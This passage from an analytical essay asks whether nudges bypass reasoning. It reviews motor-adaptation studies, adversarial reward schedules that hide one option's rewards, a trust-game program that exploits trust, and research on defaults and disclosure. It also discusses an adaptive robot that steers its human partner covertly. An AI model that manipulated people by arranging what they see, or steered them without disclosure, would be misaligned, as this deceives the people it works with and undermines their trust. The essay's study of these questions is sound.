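Implicit correction would probably also work in the opposite direction from what a robot's designer might expect. Suppose a robot pulls slightly clockwise at the start of every lift for a month, while its partner tries to lift the table straight. If people adapt to the pull as they adapt to a rotated cursor, the partner will implicitly learn to push anticlockwise to cancel it. When the robot stops pulling, the table will swing anticlockwise.

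The partner would have to learn the clockwise movement through repetition before their arms started that way automatically. People become biased towards movements they have made many times, but Tsay and colleagues report that this bias almost disappears when people take longer to start moving, and that its implicit part is under 5°. A robot could therefore avoid most of the bias by waiting a moment before each lift.

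There are other reasons to doubt that implicit learning would have much effect on slower joint tasks. It depends on seeing the result of a movement almost immediately. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* (2025) notes that a delay severely weakens it, whereas deliberate strategies still work well. Implicit learning also applies mostly to movements close to the practised direction, and little of it transfers to the other arm. Someone who plans a week's work with a software agent and sees the results only at the end of the week will not adapt to the agent in this way.

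Even with a table, implicit learning is more likely to change how people carry out a decision than which decision they make. A drift of 25° won't make someone turn the table clockwise when they meant to turn it the other way, but it might make them scrape the door frame or put a foot nearer to a step than they intended, which could still hurt them. Older people may be at particular risk because, according to Tsay and colleagues, they adapt implicitly at least as much as younger people but are much worse at finding the strategies people use to recover from drift.

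### Placing rewards to steer choices

Practice can also shape people's choices. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), Dan and Loewenstein launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models of how people choose could work better than psychological rules of thumb for influencing their choices. People would choose between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many small rewards as possible. Competitors had to decide when each option would give a reward, with the aim of drawing people towards one option, the target. They had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so they couldn't favour the target by giving it more.

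Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used the same task in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, on data from 484 people who had played without this kind of interference. They then trained a second program against the first, rewarding it whenever the simulated person chose the target. Finally, they used the second program to place rewards for 157 people online, who earned a cent for each reward they found.

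These people chose the target 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compare this with 50%, the rate one might expect when both options have the same number of rewards, but they had no separate control group. The program had done slightly better against the simulated people, who chose the target 76% of the time.

The program worked mainly by controlling what people found out. In the simulations, it began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once someone had settled on the target, it placed the other option's rewards on turns when that person was unlikely to choose it, so they never saw them. A made-up example shows what a perfect version of this would look like:

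| | Target | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards available over 100 turns | 25 | 25 |
| Times the person chooses it | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards the person finds | 25 | 0 |
| How often it seems to pay | 36% | 0% |

To this person, the target looks clearly better. They cannot see that the other option was giving rewards when they weren't choosing it.

A later entry in the competition did about as well without a trained model of people. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) designed an algorithm on the assumption that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If people tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. This algorithm too hid most of the other option's rewards. People chose the target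 69.8% of the time, and the algorithm beat every other entry.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports on the competition. According to Technion UK's (2025) summary of the results, the most effective schedule came from a mathematical model called CATIE. This ranking presumably covers only schedules fixed in advance, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm adjusted to each person's choices as they made them.

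### Good reasoning from arranged evidence

Someone who keeps choosing the option that has rewarded them more often is responding to evidence, which most people would call sensible, but the program arranged that evidence to mislead them. The reward experiments therefore look more like exploiting people's reasoning, in roughly Renzo's sense, than bypassing it in the no-input sense. They resemble Keeling's case of the person who reasons perfectly from half the facts, except that here the program selects which half to show by predicting where the person will look.

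This left the people in the competition somewhat worse off. With Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm, they earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. The target was no worse than the other option, but people had good reason to keep trying both.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think the pattern attracted people for its own sake. If so, it bypassed their reasoning in the non-rational sense, because a cent that arrives as part of a regular pattern is worth no more than one that doesn't. But the target had also paid better in people's experience, which could explain their preference even if they had no liking for patterns. The researchers didn't ask people whether they had noticed the pattern, and acknowledge that they can't separate several possible explanations.

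Dezfouli and colleagues tried their method on two other tasks, which bear on different senses of bypassing. In a trust game, people could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The program received triple the amount invested and decided how much to pay back. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It relied on people's sensible tendency to trust a partner who has treated them well. A version trained to be fair used the same tendency to bring both sides to similar totals.

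The other task is more like the drifting arm. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. Over 350 turns, they made an average of 11.7 mistakes when the program chose the order of the symbols, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. They knew the rule and were trying to follow it, and the order gave them no reason to break it. So arranging a task can apparently cause actions that people's reasoning doesn't support, though here it caused only about two extra mistakes per person.

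Stopping to think might well prevent some of those slips, just as waiting before a movement reduces the bias from repetition. It would be less help to someone choosing between the two options, because thinking harder about the rewards they have found won't reveal the ones they missed. They would need to know something that nobody told them in the competition, such as that each option has exactly 25 rewards.

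Telling people the total number of rewards on each side would also help to show whether they were reasoning or had merely formed a habit. Suppose someone has found 20 rewards on the left by turn 60. If they know the totals, they can work out that the left has at most five more rewards over the remaining 40 turns, so it makes sense to try the right. Someone who had been weighing the evidence should do so straight away. If they understood the totals and still kept choosing the left while trying to earn as much as they could, their choices would be going against what they knew, as people's arm movements did when they drifted away from the target.

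## Experiments and surveys on defaults, disclosure and acceptance

Telling people what is influencing them is also the usual way to test nudges. Most of these experiments use defaults, which are the closest thing in public policy to a table that a robot has left half turned. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues quote the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thought that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, a default should lose much of its effect once people know about it. But people might also keep a default because they take it as advice, or because they can't be bothered to change it. These explanations make different predictions:

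| Why people keep the default | Tell them it may influence them | Tell them someone picked it at random | Make switching effortless |
|---|---|---|---|
| They haven't noticed the influence | Weaker effect | Weaker effect, since this also draws attention to it | Little change |
| They take it as advice | Little change | No effect left | Little change |
| They can't be bothered to change it | Little change | Little change | No effect left |

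Real defaults probably work in several of these ways at once, so the experiments are better at showing that an explanation is incomplete than at identifying the best one.

### Who set the default, and why

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments about organ donation and saving for retirement. They concluded that defaults work partly because a policymaker's choice of default can reveal what the policymaker thinks. Levy's argument that defaults are unspoken recommendations depends on something like this being true, though other explanations may also account for some of the effect.

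*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting out with opting in. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the studies, the effect was *d* = 0.68, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically vary. The results varied widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the data sets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two.

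The researchers considered three explanations for these differences:

- **Endorsement:** people think that whoever set the default is recommending it.
- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort.
- **Endowment:** people treat the default as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose.

Hardly any of the original experimenters had measured endorsement, endowment or ease, so two trained coders read the designs and rated how strongly each default was likely to trigger them. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with an effect about 0.32 larger. Defaults that triggered endowment had effects about 0.31 larger than those that didn't. Ease made no detectable difference.

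This seems to count against Grundmann's suspicion that people keep defaults out of laziness. But the coders were guessing what participants thought, and few of the experimenters had varied how hard it was to opt out. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these experiments with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. That extra effort presumably affects whether people there opt out.

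The endowment result is also a difficulty for Levy's view. If a form's designer could just as easily have ticked the other box, pre-ticking this one doesn't make switching a real loss. So a default may convey advice to someone while also bypassing her reasoning in the non-rational sense.

A more direct test is to vary who set the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, which found that defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them. People also give less weight to advice from someone they distrust. Suspicious people may instead read the form more carefully and so overcome their inertia, but either way they are responding to something relevant.

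Bruns and Perino got a less clear result in an experiment on paying for climate protection. Some people saw a default amount and others an explicit recommendation, with or without information about who was behind it. Naming either an expert or a political regulator made the interventions less effective, whereas naming an expert should make defaults more effective if people treat them as advice. Participants evidently took the source into account, which someone who was merely lazy would not do, but they didn't defer to expertise. They may have resented the source or doubted its motives.

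This experiment also compared a default with a recommendation in words, which few nudge researchers have done. Both made people more likely to give exactly the suggested amount, but there was no evidence that either changed average contributions. Bruns (2019) reports in *Environmental Policy*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, that compared with recommendations, defaults could reduce giving by people who were already highly motivated.

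### Choosing treatment at the end of life

Loewenstein and colleagues tested disclosure on a more serious subject. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care you would want if you were dying and too ill to say. The article reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. Their average age was about 50.

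People chose an overall goal and then accepted or refused five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, or left the decision to someone else. At random, they got a form with the answers already set either to prolong life or to put comfort first. Some learned about the defaults before they began. The others learned afterwards, and everyone then filled in a second form with no defaults. These are the percentages who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments:

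| When people chose | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| On a blank form, after learning what the first form had done | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the effect of the defaults without eliminating it. Loewenstein and colleagues take this as good news for policymakers, who could disclose their nudges and still use them.

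The warning also comes close to the test that could separate Levy's explanation from Grundmann's. Participants learned from it that the researchers had divided them into two groups with opposite defaults, so they had little reason to read their own default as a recommendation, yet a gap of about ten points remained. Anyone who understood the warning and still kept the default must have had some other reason, such as inertia or a particular way of thinking about the treatment that the form had already prompted.

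It's harder to say what produced the rest of the original gap. The warning both exposed the influence and removed the implied advice, so either change could explain why the defaults became weaker. A cleaner design would add a third group told that doctors chose the default deliberately. If Levy is right, the default should affect this group more than it affects people who know it was chosen at random.

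Two further details suggest that reasoning played some part. The defaults had no effect on people's overall goal. More than 75% chose comfort whichever form they had, perhaps because they already knew what they wanted. With either default, people who had read the warning left the choice of specific treatments to someone else about six or seven percentage points less often than people who hadn't. That difference might be chance, but one would expect it if the warning made them stop and decide.

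### Eight euros for the climate

Answers in the advance-directive study did not determine anyone's medical care, whereas *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) used real money. According to Bruns's thesis, 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg each received €10 and decided how much of it to give to a fund that buys and cancels European carbon permits. One group typed an amount into an empty box. The rest could press one button to give €8 or another to type a different amount.

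Some of those who saw the €8 button also read a message saying that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the messages significantly changed this effect. The researchers had expected that warning people about the influence might irritate them into giving less, a response psychologists call reactance. They found no sign that the messages made people angrier or more likely to see the default as a threat to their freedom.

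However, the experiment had about a hundred students in each of its five groups, so it could have missed a modest weakening. An earlier version of *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, based on 214 students from Rotterdam, called the evidence on the message about influence "somewhat inconclusive".

In that earlier sample, only about 12% of students gave exactly €8. Most of those who saw the button must therefore have rejected it and typed in their own figure, so the default can't have bypassed their reasoning in the no-input sense. Perhaps seeing €8 made giving €4 seem stingy. Or perhaps the default had no effect on most of them, and the few who accepted it raised the average.

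### Does honesty make nudges stronger?

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) has since pooled 117 results from 23 publications, involving 15,855 people. On average, people were slightly more likely to go along with a nudge when they were told about it. The difference was 0.12 on a scale much like *d*, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.23. Disclosure had no clear effect on what people thought of the nudge or whoever was behind it.

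The evidence does not clearly show that disclosing a nudge makes it more effective. The researchers tried three ways of correcting for missing or selectively published results. Two put the estimated benefit of disclosure slightly below zero, and the third raised it to 0.40. When they looked only at experiments that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked equally well.

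Some of the disclosures also appealed to participants for help. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, quotes one which told them that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many of the people reading such messages were online workers whose pay depended on a researcher's approval. In one experiment, a disclosure message changed behaviour by itself, apparently by more than the default did.

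The safest conclusion is that telling people about a default usually does little to weaken its effect. There is much less evidence about other nudges, since 103 of the 117 results concern defaults. Only two results come from field studies, both about food, and disclosure made almost no difference in them.

### Knowing about an influence and still following it

An influence that depended on secrecy would fade once people understood it. So if a default still works after people have understood a disclosure about it, it doesn't need to bypass their reasoning by staying hidden. It may still be hidden in practice, because most organisations that set defaults don't warn people about them.

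But people often don't understand these disclosures. Michaelsen found several studies in which about half the participants, or fewer, correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about what they had read. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out.

Disclosing a default can lower its uptake only slightly even when the default works only on people who don't notice it. Suppose a default sways 20% of people who haven't noticed it and nobody who has, and that disclosure cuts the share who don't notice from 67% to 40%. The default would then sway about 13% of people without disclosure and 8% with it. Researchers would need more than a thousand people in each group to detect that roughly five-point difference reliably, but the largest comparison in the 2025 meta-analysis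 had 1,219 people in total.

Even a perfectly understood disclosure wouldn't settle whether people were reasoning, because an influence can continue after disclosure in either case. The people who reached for a target while ignoring a misleading cursor knew it was misleading, but knowing this didn't stop their hands from drifting. Someone who follows a colleague's good advice also keeps following it after the colleague says "I'm trying to persuade you", because they don't object to being persuaded that way.

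Looking at which nudges fail when people learn about them helps to tell these cases apart. If people weigh up a nudge's purpose, disclosure should weaken nudges towards things they don't want and have no effect on the others. The few exceptions in Michaelsen's review loosely fit this prediction. In a hypothetical choice of apartment fittings, disclosure made a default less effective when the default favoured luxury extras but not when it favoured environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery.

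In a third case, a disclosed default reduced the share of people giving some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Some people may never have much wanted to give, or they may have disliked someone steering their generosity. Three results out of several dozen are weak evidence, and some may be due to chance. Still, an experiment designed around this contrast would reveal more about reasoning than another one showing that a popular default still works after a warning.

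### How much do nudges change?

All this assumes that nudges have an effect. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects by Mertens and colleagues put the average at *d* = 0.43, as the research-methods blog Data Colada reports. If the true average were that large, the average person with a nudge would score higher than about 67% of people without one, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

Replies soon followed. Researchers and journals tend to publish impressive results and leave disappointing ones unpublished, which inflates the average published effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical methods to correct for this. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected estimate as 0.04, which would put the average person with a nudge above only about 52% of people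 without one. A second team, Szászi and colleagues, got −0.01.

Averages like these can also mislead because they combine very different studies. Data Colada objected to this pooling, according to Maier and colleagues' reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. You can learn little about pension defaults, calorie labels or tax letters from an average over all three. Maier and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) quotes their view that "some nudges might be effective" even though the average nudge isn't.

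In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without paying people, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. They also adjusted for publication bias, and František Bartoš worked on both papers, so the two findings aren't wholly independent. The sceptics do seem to have the stronger case about the original average, since 0.43 is hard to defend as a forecast of the next nudge's effect.

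Defaults may be an exception. When Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected for missing studies, the average effect rose from 0.68 to 0.80, although they warn that one of their tests for bias is unreliable when results vary this much. A nudge has to change behaviour to do so by bypassing reasoning, so the claim that nudges bypass reasoning is easier to defend for defaults than for nudges in general.

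The dispute also affects how to read the disclosure experiments, because disclosure can't weaken a nudge that wasn't working. Michaelsen mentions a vaccination study in which disclosing three nudges made no difference, but none of the nudges had increased people's intentions to get vaccinated. Only some of the disclosure experiments had a group without a nudge, which is needed to check whether the nudge worked.

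### What people say they accept

Surveys ask people to judge nudges rather than observing them being nudged. Bruns's thesis cites a nationally representative American survey by Cass Sunstein, published in 2016, that found widespread support for nudges, and a study that found general support in six European countries. It also cites a 2013 study by Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, in which people read short descriptions of nudges and a sizeable share had reservations about the ones they saw as covert.

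People also preferred overt influence in other surveys. Michaelsen describes one in which people were more supportive of telling employees about the benefits of a basic medical plan than of enrolling them in it by default.

Comparing information with automatic enrolment has the same flaw as comparing a robot's silent turn with its sentence about the sensor, because two things change at once. Information is more open, but it also leaves employees' enrolment unchanged until they act. People who dislike the default may object to its secrecy or to being put in a medical plan they never chose. Michaelsen suggests asking people about the same nudge with and without a disclosure.

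People who experience a nudge seem to mind less than those who read about one. In most of the experiments that measured this, knowing about the default made participants feel no less free, no less satisfied with their choice, and little or no more manipulated. Perhaps people object to secrecy less when they experience it than when they read about it, or perhaps the choices were too trivial for participants to care about, since they were often giving up a few minutes or a bit of money they hadn't expected to get.

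Surveys like these measure what people will tolerate. Respondents can't observe what the employee in the example is thinking, and the people whose arms drifted in the cursor experiments couldn't even report what was happening in their own minds. A respondent may wrongly think that defaults work on the unconscious, or may approve of a default that exploits their own inertia.

Acceptance matters for a different reason. Davis's point about persuading people against their will could apply to silent steering too. If a removal man is happy for the robot to set the starting angle, that removes one objection to its doing so, whether or not he reasons about the angle when he lifts. But a national majority in favour of nudges can't consent on his behalf, and a robot that works with him every day can ask him whether he minds.

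### A partner who adapts to one person

The findings about who set a default probably apply best to robots. Someone filling in a pension form may not know who chose the default or how good their judgement is, but a person who has carried thirty tables with the same robot can judge it by its record. If Tannenbaum and colleagues are right about distrust, the robot's starting angle should influence that person less after a few bad exits.

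The timing of disclosure also matters more in this setting. Michaelsen found two studies in which people thought worse of whoever had set a default when they learned about it afterwards, whereas telling them beforehand generally did not have this effect. That lower opinion matters little to a researcher who will never see the participants again, but a robot that admits after a month that it has been choosing the angles to suit itself still has to carry tables with the same person. It would do better to tell them on the first day.

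The small average effects are much less reassuring about a robot than about a government. Everyone in the Rotterdam and Hamburg experiment who saw a default saw the same €8, but an agent that adapts can try something else. Suppose it can arrange a task in ten ways, and for a particular person only one has any effect, making them 20 points more likely to go along. The average effect across the ten is two points, which would be considered negligible in a meta-analysis, but an agent that finds the one that works and keeps using it gets nearly all of the 20. With one person, it could take dozens of tries to tell a real effect from luck, though an agent could get a head start from records of other people.

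Adaptation also makes it harder to decide what the robot should disclose. A warning such as "I may leave the table half turned" is accurate at first, but if the person starts ignoring the angle, the planner may switch to lifting a moment early, which the warning doesn't cover. Telling the person what the robot is trying to achieve would cover both tactics. In the climate experiment, disclosing the default's purpose didn't significantly weaken its effect, but many students presumably shared that purpose. These experiments didn't test disclosure of a purpose that served the researchers instead, such as saving their battery.

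Working with one person for a long time allows a test that a one-off form can't. Before some lifts, chosen at random, the robot could say that it had set the angle to point its sensor at the door, and before others that the angle was an accident. Over a few hundred lifts, an experimenter could see whether this particular person gives the angle more weight when there is a reason behind it.
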